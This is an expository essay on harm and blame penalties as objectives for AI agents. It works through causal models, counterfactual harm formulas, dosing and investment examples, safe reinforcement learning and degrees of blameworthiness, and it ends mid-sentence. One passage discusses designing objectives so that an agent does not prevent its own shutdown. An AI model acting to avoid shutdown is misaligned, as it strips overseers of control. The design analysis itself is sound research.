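# Penalising harm and penalising blame: two decision objectives for AI agents compared

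## The choice of objective and the causal ideas behind it

An AI agent that acts on someone's behalf needs an objective, a rule that scores each available action so that the agent can choose the one with the highest score. The score usually measures how good the results are likely to be. Designers who also care how the results come about can subtract a penalty for the agent's part in them, and researchers have defined two such penalties mathematically. A harm penalty lowers an action's score to the extent that a person ends up worse off than they would have been under some default action, such as leaving them alone. A blame penalty lowers the score to the extent that the agent is to blame for a bad outcome the designers named in advance.

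A designer can penalise an agent for the loss it causes someone or for its blame for a named outcome. In many cases the choice makes no difference. A doctor who carelessly kills a healthy patient with the wrong drug has harmed the patient and is to blame for the death. But suppose the patient was already dying, and the doctor gave a useless drug when a good one was available. The patient is no worse off than with no treatment, yet the doctor is plainly to blame. Or suppose the doctor gave the best drug there was, and the patient died of an allergy that nobody could have foreseen. The patient was harmed, but few people would blame the doctor for it.

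Both ideas depend on claims about what would have happened otherwise. Making such claims exact takes some machinery.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations that determines each variable from its causes and background noise, so it can be used to compute what would follow from any action. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) lists its four parts: background variables from outside the model, variables inside it, a function for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

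*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates the idea with a forest fire. An arsonist drops a lit match (MD = 1) or does not (MD = 0), lightning strikes (L = 1) or does not (L = 0), and the forest burns (FF = 1) or does not (FF = 0). If either the match or the lightning is enough to start the fire, the equation for the fire is FF = max(L, MD). If the fire needs both, the equation is FF = min(L, MD). Background factors determine whether the arsonist drops the match and whether lightning strikes. Halpern calls a setting of these factors a context. In each context, the equations have exactly one solution, provided that no variable affects its own causes.

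An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if the police confiscate the matches, MD = 0 replaces the earlier equation for MD. If there is lightning, the forest still burns under the first equation for FF but not under the second.

Intervening is different from observing. Suppose the arsonist goes out only on stormy nights. Seeing that he has dropped no match then gives some reason to expect no lightning, but taking away his matches does not make lightning less likely.

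### The treatment model

A slightly larger model from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) serves as a test case for both penalties. A patient has a disease, and an agent can give no treatment, treatment 1 or treatment 2. Three independent hidden traits decide what happens. Half of all patients are robust, meaning they survive the disease untreated. Forty percent are resistant to treatment 1, which has no effect on them, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2, which kills them.

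Write Y₀, Y₁ and Y₂ for the patient's outcome under no treatment, treatment 1 and treatment 2, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. The equations are short:

- Y₀ = 1 if the patient is robust.
- Y₁ = 1 if the patient is robust or not resistant.
- Y₂ = 1 if the patient is not allergic.

The survival rate without treatment is therefore 0.5. Under treatment 1 a patient dies only if they are both not robust and resistant, which has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the survival rate is 0.8. Under treatment 2 the allergic patients die and everyone else lives, so the rate is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 again. Multiplying out the three traits gives eight kinds of patient:

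| Robust | Resistant to 1 | Allergic to 2 | Share of patients | Y₀ | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 0.24 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| no | no | no | 0.24 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 0.06 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | no | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

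The two treatments save the same number of people, but Richens and colleagues observe that doctors favour treatment 1, because it kills nobody who would have lived without it.

### Interventional and counterfactual quantities

"If I take an aspirin, will my headache go?" is a question about an intervention, while the harder question "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is about a counterfactual. Suppose that in a trial, half the people who take aspirin lose their headaches, and so do half the people who don't. Aspirin might do nothing, or it might cure exactly the headaches that would have lasted and prolong exactly those that would have gone. The trial results would be the same either way. But if someone took aspirin and recovered, the aspirin certainly didn't stop their headache in the first case and certainly did in the second.

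An interventional quantity is anything one can compute from the probability of each outcome under each action, considered separately. A counterfactual quantity depends on the joint probability of what happened and what would have happened to the same person under another action. In the table above, one can compute any interventional quantity from the last three columns taken one at a time, weighted by the shares, but a counterfactual quantity requires comparing entries across a row.

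*From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) gives a typical query of the harder kind, which is whether patients who went untreated and died would have lived with treatment. To answer it, one first uses the facts to narrow down the background, then changes the action and solves the equations again. Untreated patients who died must belong to the last four rows, which have a total share of 0.5. Those who would have lived under treatment 1 make up 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, so the probability that these patients would have lived under treatment 1 is 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.6.

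A trial alone could not establish that 0.6, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. More generally, Wu and Wang (2026) explain in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* that randomised data can show the distribution of outcomes under each action, but not how those outcomes are paired within one person. They therefore class the treatment harm rate, the share of people whom a treatment leaves worse off, as a counterfactual quantity. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more broadly that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not determine the effects of actions, and experimental data do not determine what would have happened otherwise.

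In the treatment model, the survival rates of 0.5 and 0.8 do not determine what share of patients treatment 2 kills who would have lived untreated. If the traits are independent, the share is 0.1, against zero for treatment 1. Without that assumption, it could be as low as zero, if the allergy occurred only in patients who were not robust, or as high as 0.2, if it occurred only in robust patients. The figure of 0.1 therefore depends on the assumption as much as on anything a trial could measure. Counterfactual answers usually require extra assumptions of this kind. Wu and Wang list several, including monotonicity, which in a case like this would mean that the treatment never makes anyone worse off. Where no such assumption is credible, one can still compute a range.

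### Actual cause

Blame for an outcome seems to require having caused it. The obvious test for causation is the but-for test used in law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. This test works in most ordinary cases but fails in the following simple one. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it, while Billy stands by with a rock he would have thrown if she had not. The bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, so by this test her throw did not cause the shattering. Billy never threw his rock, so he did not cause it either, and the test leaves the shattering with no cause.

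Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) write the story as two equations in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Billy throws if and only if Suzy does not, so BT = 1 − ST, and the bottle shatters if either throws, so BS = max(ST, BT). Setting ST to 0 changes BT to 1, so BS stays at 1. Simple dependence therefore fails to identify Suzy's throw as a cause, because removing her throw triggers Billy's.

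Their remedy is to hold some of the facts still. In the actual course of events Billy did not throw. Keep BT at 0, then set ST to 0, and the bottle survives. An event is an actual cause of an outcome, on this definition, if three conditions hold:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that with those variables frozen at their actual values a change in the event would have undone the outcome.
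3. The event contains nothing superfluous, so that throwing a rock and sneezing does not count as a cause when throwing the rock would do.

Halpern introduced the second condition in this form in 2015. Earlier versions, which he developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, also allowed other variables to be set to values they never took, so irrelevant precautions could count as causes. In one example, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, a bodyguard who doesn't know this adds an antidote, and the man lives. Under the earlier versions, the antidote caused his survival because it would have mattered if the coffee had been poisoned. Under the 2015 version, which only allows variables to be frozen at their actual values, the antidote is not a cause by itself.

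The newer version also has trouble when the assassin adds the poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Since the poison was actually added, the definition allows it to be held fixed, and the antidote then counts as a cause of the man's survival, even though the bodyguard's act prompted the threat it neutralised. Halpern concedes that no variant of the definition handles this case correctly on its own, and he turns to judgments about which events are normal. He also admits that he knows of no way to prove that a definition of cause is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. Any blame penalty based on actual cause will reflect these verdicts, including the odd ones.

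### What the agent believes and what it maximises

Causing a death is not enough for blame if the agent had no way of knowing that it would. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore assess blame relative to the agent's epistemic state, which is its probabilities over causal models, and over the contexts within them, before it acts. A doctor who doesn't know whether a patient has high blood pressure is ignorant of the context, while one who doesn't know that the drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure is ignorant of the model's equations. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add the agent's utilities to the epistemic state, because their measure of blame also depends on how much utility the agent would have given up by acting differently.

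In the treatment model, if a doctor knows the equations but nothing about the individual patient, the doctor's epistemic state is the eight shares in the table. A positive allergy test rules out four of the rows, and treatment 2 is fatal in the four that remain. A doctor who has never heard of the allergy gives no weight to any model in which treatment 2 kills.

Whether that last doctor escapes blame depends on whose probabilities are used. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not use the beliefs of a doctor too lazy to read the warnings, or a drunk driver's beliefs about the risk of an accident. Their definition accepts any probability distribution, so the designer of a blame-penalised agent has to choose one. Using the agent's own beliefs is risky because the agent could then lower its penalty by avoiding information. For the harm penalty, Richens and colleagues assume that the true causal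 model is known.

Most learning agents today do without any of this. They maximise a factual objective, which is the expected value of a score J that depends only on the context x, the action a and the outcome y that occurs:

E[J | a, x] = Σ P(y | a, x) · J(a, x, y), summed over the outcomes y.

Expected reward in reinforcement learning is the standard example. The agent receives a reward for each outcome, usually with later rewards counting for less, and learns to choose the actions with the highest average total. This objective is attractive because one can estimate that average from records of contexts, actions and outcomes, without a causal model. But with a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, treatments 1 and 2 both score 0.8, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

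Making the agent cautious does not fix this. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and give back the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to the return whatever the market does. Suppose the assistant maximises the expected return minus λ times its variance, where λ sets the assistant's aversion to risk. (Variance is not strictly the average of a fixed score, but it also depends only on the outcomes under each action taken separately.) The assistant enlarges the investment if λ is below 0.003125 and cancels it if λ is above that. It does not make the $10 trade at any value of λ, because the trade leaves Alice's market risk in place and the objective penalises the assistant for that risk as if the assistant had created it. A designer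 can always adjust the score to favour the trade, or to count deaths after treatment 2 as worse, but Richens and colleagues prove that under mild conditions every factual objective leads to needless harm after some change in the environment.

Penalising harm or blame also differs from minimising the probability of the bad outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe an agent beside a lever. If he leaves it alone, six people die. If he pulls it, five still die and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. Whatever he does, he bears no blame for the five deaths, and if inaction is the default, he does those five people no harm either. Under a penalty based on the probability of their deaths, he would still receive the full penalty for all five.

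In that example, pulling the lever is the best choice on any of these measures, although the penalty differs. The best choice can change when the alternatives require a large sacrifice. If Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would hardly blame him for doing nothing, but an agent minimising the probability of Tom's death would make the sacrifice every time. The best choice can also change when the blame measure depends on actual cause. The bottle shatters whatever Suzy does, so minimising the probability that it shatters gives her no reason not to throw, whereas a penalty for being a cause does.

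The difference matters for an agent that should not prevent its own shutdown but need not stop others from preventing it. Minimising the probability that anyone prevents the shutdown would give the agent a reason to police others, whereas penalising only what the agent adds to that probability by acting would not. A blame penalty does not automatically remove the reason to police others. If the agent could easily have stopped someone else from interfering and did nothing, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure assigns it some blame, because the measure compares its inaction with the better alternative.

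## Counterfactual harm and the harm-penalised objective

### The comparative account of harm

The harm penalty comes from the counterfactual comparative account of harm in moral philosophy. On this account, an event harms a person if they would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the account in terms of possible worlds, comparing how well off the person is in the actual world with how well off they are in the most similar world where the event did not happen.

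The account concerns overall harm. A surgeon who removes a tumour and leaves a scar makes the patient worse off in one respect, but has not harmed them in this sense if they are better off on the whole. Hanna agrees with the philosopher Ben Bradley that an agent's intentions, and whether the act was permissible, affect only how blameworthy the agent is, not how much harm the act does. A boulder that falls on a hiker does the same harm whether or not somebody pushed it.

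In the abstract printed in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh calls these accounts dominant, though his paper argues against them. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, replies to five objections, including that the account finds many harms where there is only one. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, who base a rival definition on actual cause, quote Bradley's view that the account faces counterexamples that seem fatal. Richens and colleagues still adopt it. They think the problem cases go away once one specifies the default action and causal routes used in the comparison.

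### The formula for harm

To make the account computable, Richens and colleagues use a structural causal model in place of the most similar possible world, and a default action, written ā, in place of the event's not happening. Suppose the agent takes action a in context x, and the outcome is y. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}, summed over the outcomes y′.

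The symbols have these meanings:

- U is the utility of the person affected. It describes that person's preferences, and the agent may be pursuing something else entirely.
- Y(ā) is the outcome under the default action, and y′ is one value it might have taken.
- P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) is the probability that the default action would have led to y′, given everything that did happen.
- U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y) is how much better off the person would have been under the default action.
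- max{0, …} keeps that difference if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative.

The context x is the same on both sides of the comparison because the action cannot affect it. The formula for benefit, b(a, x, y), is identical except that the two utilities change places. Before acting, the agent does not know y, so it averages over the possible outcomes:

E[h | a, x] = Σ P(y | a, x) · h(a, x, y), summed over the outcomes y.

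The max matters most when an action helps some people and hurts others. Suppose a drug adds three years to one patient's life and takes three years from another's. The average change is zero, so without the max the drug would count as harmless. With the max, the second patient's loss counts in full, and the expected harm is 1.5 years per patient. The max does not separate gains and losses within one person's life, though. The surgical patient's scar and cure both go into a single utility before the comparison.

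In the treatment model, let the default be no treatment and let utility be 1 for survival and 0 for death. Nobody who survives is harmed, because no outcome is better than survival. A patient who dies after treatment 2 would have had a 0.5 chance of surviving untreated, so the harm is 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. Since 20% of patients die after treatment 2, its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The expected harm of treatment 1 is 0, because everyone who dies after it would also have died untreated.

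### Why a utility maximiser is indifferent to harm

Expected harm and expected benefit have a simple relation to expected utility. For any number u,

max{0, u} − max{0, −u} = u.

If u is positive, the first term is u and the second is zero. If u is negative, the first is zero and the second is −u, which the minus sign turns back into u. Now let u be the person's gain over the default, U(a, x, y) − U(ā, x, y′). The first term is then the benefit and the second is the harm. Averaging over all pairs of outcomes gives

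E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x] = Σ P(Y(a) = y, Y(ā) = y′ | x) · [U(a, x, y) − U(ā, x, y′)].

The part of the sum that contains U(a, x, y) does not depend on y′, so it reduces to the ordinary expected utility of a. The other part reduces to the expected utility of ā in the same way. The result is

E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x] = E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x].

Expected benefit minus expected harm is thus exactly what the action adds to expected utility over the default. (The derivation assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome.)

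Harm and benefit are both counterfactual quantities, because they depend on how a person's outcome under one action compares with the outcome the same person would have had under another. Expected benefit minus expected harm is interventional, because it depends only on the average utility under each action. An agent that maximises expected utility responds only to this difference. If one action has K more expected benefit and K more expected harm than another, the two have the same expected utility, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

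Treatment 1 saves the lives of 30% of patients, while treatment 2 saves 40% but kills 10%, so both raise the survival rate by 30 percentage points compared with no treatment. A utility maximiser accepts one extra death caused by treatment for each extra life saved.

### The harm-penalised objective

Richens and colleagues change that rate of exchange by subtracting harm a second time, with a weight λ:

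V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ · h(a, x, y).

The agent chooses the action with the highest expected V. Using the identity above, one can rewrite this as

E[V | a, x] = E[U | ā, x] + E[b | a, x] − (1 + λ) · E[h | a, x].

The first term is the same for every action, so the agent is really comparing benefit with (1 + λ) times harm. It will accept one more unit of expected harm only in return for at least 1 + λ more units of expected benefit. At λ = 0 the agent is the indifferent utility maximiser again. A negative λ would make it seek harm out, giving up some utility to cause more. The scores in the treatment model are:

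| Action | Expected utility | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Harm-penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.1λ |

Any λ above zero makes treatment 1 the best choice. If treatment 1 is out of stock, the choice depends on the size of λ. Treatment 2 offers four units of benefit for each unit of harm, so the agent uses it if 1 + λ is less than 4 and leaves the patient untreated if 1 + λ is more than 4. At λ = 5, for instance, the agent withholds a treatment that would raise the survival rate from 50% to 80%. A harm-penalised agent can therefore let more people die than a utility maximiser would, and how many more depends on the λ its designer chooses.

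### The investment assistant

Alice's $80 investment shows how a harm penalty differs from a risk penalty. Richens and colleagues assume that its return is normally distributed, with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The default is to leave the investment alone.

An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the stake by 20, the largest multiple available. The expected return rises from $100 to $2,000, but if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

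A harm-averse assistant maximises the expected return minus λ times the expected harm. Multiplying the stake by K, where K is more than 1, harms Alice only when the return is negative, which happens about 16% of the time. She then loses K times what she would have lost. The expected harm is $8.33 for each unit by which K exceeds 1, or about $158 at K = 20, so multiplying by 20 scores 2,000 − 158λ. The trade that adds a certain $10 never leaves Alice worse off, so it scores 110 at every λ. The assistant therefore makes the trade when λ is above about 11.9, whereas the risk-averse assistant never does. It never chooses a multiple between 1 and 20, because the score is linear in K and the best multiple is always at one end of the range. At K = 1 the score is only 100, which is less than the trade's.

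If the assistant cancels the investment, Alice loses any return above the $80 she gets back, and the expected harm by the formula is about $51. Shrinking the stake also costs her gains she would have made, with an expected harm of $108 times the fraction withdrawn. (Richens and colleagues give $60 instead of $108 because of a sign error, which does not affect the assistant's choice.) The harm-averse assistant neither cancels the investment nor shrinks the stake at any positive λ.

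A harm-averse assistant can still be reckless. At a λ of 11.9, it demands almost $13 of benefit for every dollar of harm, yet with λ just below that level it still puts 20 times Alice's stake on a bet that loses money about one time in six. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a harm-averse agent may handle risk badly. If Alice also dislikes large swings in her wealth, her utility function has to include that dislike, because the harm penalty does not account for it.

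### Harm along chosen causal routes

So far, harm has included every effect of replacing the actual action with the default, but sometimes only some of those effects are relevant. Richens and colleagues describe a badly designed trial in which patients get either treatment 1 or no treatment, and the untreated patients receive additional care. Comparing the two groups mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of not receiving the additional care.

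Path-specific harm deals with this by counting only some causal routes. Let g be the set of arrows in the causal diagram that the analysis is to include. For each variable, divide its direct causes into those that reach it by an arrow in g and those that do not. Then rewrite the variable's equation so that the causes in g take the values they would have under the default action, while the other causes stay at their actual values. Write Y(ā, g) for the outcome that results from setting the action to ā in this altered model. Path-specific harm is

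h_g(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā, g) = y′ | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}, summed over the outcomes y′.

Here y includes every variable that the action can affect, so all the actual values are known. Halpern's definition of actual cause also freezes variables at their actual values, but it allows any set of frozen variables that reveals a dependence, whereas here the analyst chooses the routes in advance.

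Suppose the additional care saves everyone who receives it. A patient who is not robust and is resistant to treatment 1 receives the treatment and dies. Without the treatment, this patient would have received the care and lived, so the total harm is 1. The direct harm excludes the treatment's effect on care by holding care at its actual value, which is none. The patient then dies with or without the treatment, so the direct harm is 0 and the total harm is due entirely to the loss of care.

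Across all patients, treatment 1 now has a total harm of 0.2 and no total benefit, since everyone in the untreated group survives. Its direct harm is 0 and its direct benefit is 0.3. Treatment lowers the survival rate from 1 to 0.8, so expected utility changes by −0.2. This equals total benefit minus total harm, as in the earlier identity, but not direct benefit minus direct harm, which is 0.3. A designer who penalises path-specific harm therefore cannot treat λ as a simple exchange rate between harm and benefit, as they could with total harm.

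The formula doesn't specify which routes to count. Richens and colleagues suggest that a designer could also give each route its own λ, for example a high one for harm the agent does directly and a lower one for harm that passes through other agents' actions.

### Choosing a drug dose

Richens and colleagues also applied the harm-penalised objective to a model based on clinical trials. Crippa and Orsini (2016), in *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, had combined five randomised trials of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, with roughly 1,600 patients in all and doses from 2 to 30 mg a day. The trials measured how far patients' scores fell on a 30-item symptom scale. The average improvement over placebo peaked at 10.4 points with 19.3 mg a day, and higher doses brought no substantial further change.

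Richens and colleagues turned the fitted curve into a causal model:

y = θ₁ · a + θ₂ · f(a) + ε,

where y is the improvement, a is the dose, and f is a smooth curve that lets the effect level off. The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ vary at random around their published averages, and ε is additional noise. Utility is the improvement itself, and the default is a dose of zero. For a few values of the coefficients, the drug leaves the patient worse off than no drug would. The spread of effects widens as the dose rises, while the average effect flattens out near 19 mg, so the last few milligrams add a good deal of harm and very little benefit.

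With λ at 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. By calculation from the published parameters, this cuts expected harm by nearly four-fifths and the average improvement by about 1%. A dose of about 16.3 mg gives the 90% reduction in harm and 2% smaller effect that Richens and colleagues emphasise.

With the same parameters, the expected harm at the 19.3 mg dose is only about 0.005 points, compared with an average improvement of 10.4 points, so λ had to be as large as 100 to move the dose by 2 mg. Richens and colleagues argue that a large λ is justified because medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm.

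The figure of 0.005 points is also a doubtful measure of the harm to patients. In Crippa and Orsini's analysis, the coefficients vary from one study to another, and Richens and colleagues treat this as variation in how a patient responds. Patients within a single trial differed far more, with standard deviations of 18 to 29 points, but the causal model puts those differences into ε. It assumes ε is the same for a given patient at every dose, so ε cancels in a comparison of two doses. If some patients react badly to the drug itself, the model misses most of that harm. The study shows that the best dose can depend heavily on λ, but doctors should not treat its 17.3 mg figure as a recommendation.

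### When the causal model is unknown

The formula for harm requires a causal model, and designers often have only trial results. Richens and colleagues propose using the largest amount of harm that the results allow. If the action and the outcome each have two values, the share of people who die under treatment but would have lived without it cannot exceed either the survival rate without treatment or the death rate with it:

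P(Y₀ = 1, Y₁ = 0) ≤ min{P(Y₀ = 1), P(Y₁ = 0)}.

An agent that penalises this upper limit will never choose an action over the default unless the action's benefit is at least 1 + λ times its harm. But the limit can be far above the true harm. In the treatment model, it is min{0.5, 0.2} = 0.2 for both treatments, so they tie again and the agent loses the preference for treatment 1 that the penalty was meant to give it. The agent also becomes more cautious, leaving the patient untreated whenever λ is above 1.5, even though treatment 1 does no harm.

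### Counterfactually safe reinforcement learning

An agent that makes a sequence of decisions needs a harm penalty at each step. Richens and colleagues sketch a version for reinforcement learning, in which the agent subtracts λ times the harm from each step's reward before adding the discounted value of future rewards. Li, Wu and Shi (2026) develop and test a full method along similar lines in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

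In an invented opening example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but in half the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Giving everyone surgery the first time and medication the second lowers the total to 29 and halves the rate of harm to one in four.

Li and colleagues measure harm relative to a reference action a′, such as the less aggressive treatment. For a patient in state x, the harm rate of action a is the probability that a leads to a worse outcome than a′ would have:

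HR(x; a, a′) = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x).

They also define a harm value, the expected size of the loss, which equals the expected harm of Richens and colleagues when utility is the outcome and a′ is the default. Their main results use the harm rate instead. The agent receives the outcome minus β times the harm rate, where β is the weight on harm. The rate counts the people harmed and ignores how much each one loses, so β is a penalty per person harmed, and the agent receives the same penalty for a small setback as for a disaster. If the harm value replaced the harm rate, β would play the same role as λ.

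To compute the harm rate, one has to know how a patient's outcomes under the two actions go together, which no data reveal. Li and colleagues fill the gap with a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. In the version they use, both outcomes are normally distributed with correlation ρ, and the harm rate is

HR = Φ((r′ − r) / s), with s² = σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′,

where r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under a, r′ and σ′ are those under a′, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The choice of ρ can matter a great deal. Suppose that a is better than a′ by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is then 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if ρ is 0.5, and about 1% if ρ is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

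The method first estimates the means and variances from past records, computes the harm rates and subtracts the penalty from every recorded outcome. It then runs fitted Q-iteration, a standard learning algorithm, on the adjusted records. This algorithm repeatedly estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, using its previous estimates for the value of later states. Since the penalty is already in the data, other algorithms that learn from fixed records would work too.

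Li and colleagues prove that the learned policy approaches the best possible score as the data and the number of iterations grow, if the estimated harm rates approach the true ones. They similarly bound how far its harm can differ from the best policy's, and this bound is tighter when few states have two nearly equal best actions. Neither guarantee helps if ρ is wrong, because more data would make the agent more certain of the wrong harm rate.

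In simulations with 1,000 individuals and 20 time steps, the harm-aware policy had the lowest average harm of the four policies tested and the second-highest outcome. Li and colleagues then used a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with monthly measurements over five years and four possible drug combinations, one of which served as the reference. With ρ at 0, the estimates were:

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
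|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Harm-aware, β = 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Harm-aware, β = 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 |
| Harm-aware, β = 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |
| Random choice | 3.360 | 0.339 |
| Past treatment | 3.345 | 0.383 |

At β = 5, the harm-aware policy's harm rate is 70% lower than that of the policy that ignores harm. Li and colleagues describe the two policies' outcomes as comparable, but the harm-aware policy's outcome is 16% lower. The harm-aware policy beats past treatment on both measures at every β and ρ they tested. The table is less informative about the actual amount of harm, because the other three policies' harm rates are identical at all three values of ρ, although under the formula a harm rate should change with ρ.

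The step-by-step comparison also misses delayed harm. At each step, Li and colleagues compare only the immediate outcomes of the two actions, starting from the patient's current state. Suppose a drug does as well as the reference this month but leaves the patient weaker next month. This month's penalty does not include the later effect, and next month's comparison starts from the weakened state. The later loss still lowers the agent's total outcome, but it adds no harm penalty. The sketch by Richens and colleagues also misses delayed harm whenever the damage does not show up in the immediate reward.

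## Blameworthiness, expected responsibility and the blame-penalised objective

While a harm penalty requires a default action and the utility of the person affected, a blame penalty requires a designated outcome φ and a number for how much the agent is to blame for it. Researchers call this number blame or responsibility, and their definitions differ. It can depend on how much more likely the agent made φ, on how close φ came to depending on the agent's action, or on how likely that action was to cause φ.

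### The degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from a difference in probability. For an action a and an alternative a′, let

δ(a, a′, φ) = max{0, P(φ | a) − P(φ | a′)},

where P(φ | a) is the probability, judged before acting, that φ will result if the agent does a. If the alternative would have made φ more likely, δ is zero, so an agent earns no credit for avoiding something worse.

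They then reduce the blame if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) · [N − max{0, c(a′) − c(a)}] / N.

Here c(a) is the expected cost of a, which may include effort, time, danger or distress. If the alternative costs no more than a, the fraction is 1 and the blame is δ. The number N must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner regard the size of N as partly subjective and expect it to vary with the situation.

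In the case of Bob and Tom, suppose that giving up his life has a cost of 100 units for Bob and doing nothing has a cost of 0. Tom dies for certain if Bob does nothing and lives if Bob acts, so δ is 1. Bob's blame is then 1/101, or about 0.01, if N is 101, and 0.9 if N is 1,000. His blame is therefore close to zero only if N is close to the cost of his life.

The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ is the largest value of db(a, a′, φ) over all alternatives a′. Suppose a guard who does nothing could have cut the probability of a fire by 0.3 at no cost, or by 0.9 at a cost of 80. With N at 100, the free option gives 0.3 and the costly one gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the guard's degree of blameworthiness is 0.3. With N at 200, the costly option gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which becomes the guard's degree of blameworthiness.

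In the lever case, where pulling the lever can save only the sixth person, the agent's blame depends on φ as follows if pulling costs nothing:

| Designated outcome φ | Probability if he leaves the lever | Probability if he pulls it | Blame for leaving it | Blame for pulling it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five die | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The sixth person dies | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| All six die | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
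| Somebody dies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If pulling the lever cost 25 units and N were 100, the 0.8 would fall to 0.6. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the case to argue that a better alternative creates blame for φ only if it is better in a way that affects φ. The effect of a blame penalty therefore depends heavily on how φ is worded. If φ is "somebody dies", the penalty gives the agent no reason to pull the lever.

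These degrees do not depend on the outcome. If the agent pulls the lever and the sixth person dies anyway, the agent's blame is still 0. A drunk driver who gets home safely is as blameworthy as one who hits a pedestrian, if both took the same risk. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite Cushman (2008), who found that people judge how wrong an act was largely by the agent's state of mind, but also consider what the act caused when deciding on punishment. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect autonomous agents to rely mostly on measures like blameworthiness, which an agent can compute before it acts.

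The degree of blameworthiness also leaves out intention. In the trolley problem, an agent who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one, is fully blameworthy for that death, although he meant only to save the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately and treat it, along with causation and blameworthiness, as an ingredient of moral responsibility. The formula also doesn't require φ to be bad, so the designer has to judge whether it is. For example, if Bob could have shot Tom and didn't, Bob's degree of blameworthiness for Tom's being alive is 1.

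### The degree of responsibility and its expectation

Chockler and Halpern instead define responsibility in terms of actual causation. An action's degree of responsibility for φ is 0 if the action is not an actual cause of φ. Otherwise it is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before φ depended on the action.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 6–5. Any one of the six winning voters could have reversed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote could decide the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. For a 1001–0 vote, each voter's responsibility is 1/501.

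The five voters in the 11–0 election did not actually switch, so the calculation relies on the earlier Halpern–Pearl definition of cause, which Chockler and Halpern use. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, no single vote causes an 11–0 win; only six votes together do. A designer who adopts the newer definition would therefore need another way to divide responsibility among the voters.

The measure is crude in other ways. A sole voter who elects someone 1–0 has a responsibility of 1, and so does each winning voter in a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also describe a porch that can hold 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. To make the first person more responsible, they propose giving each variable a weight. The weights make no difference here, because removing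 either load would have saved the porch, so both people have a responsibility of 1. If either load alone were enough to bring the porch down, the weights would change the two people's responsibilities from a half each to 0.9 and 0.1.

To take account of what the agent knew, Chockler and Halpern average the degree of responsibility over the agent's epistemic state:

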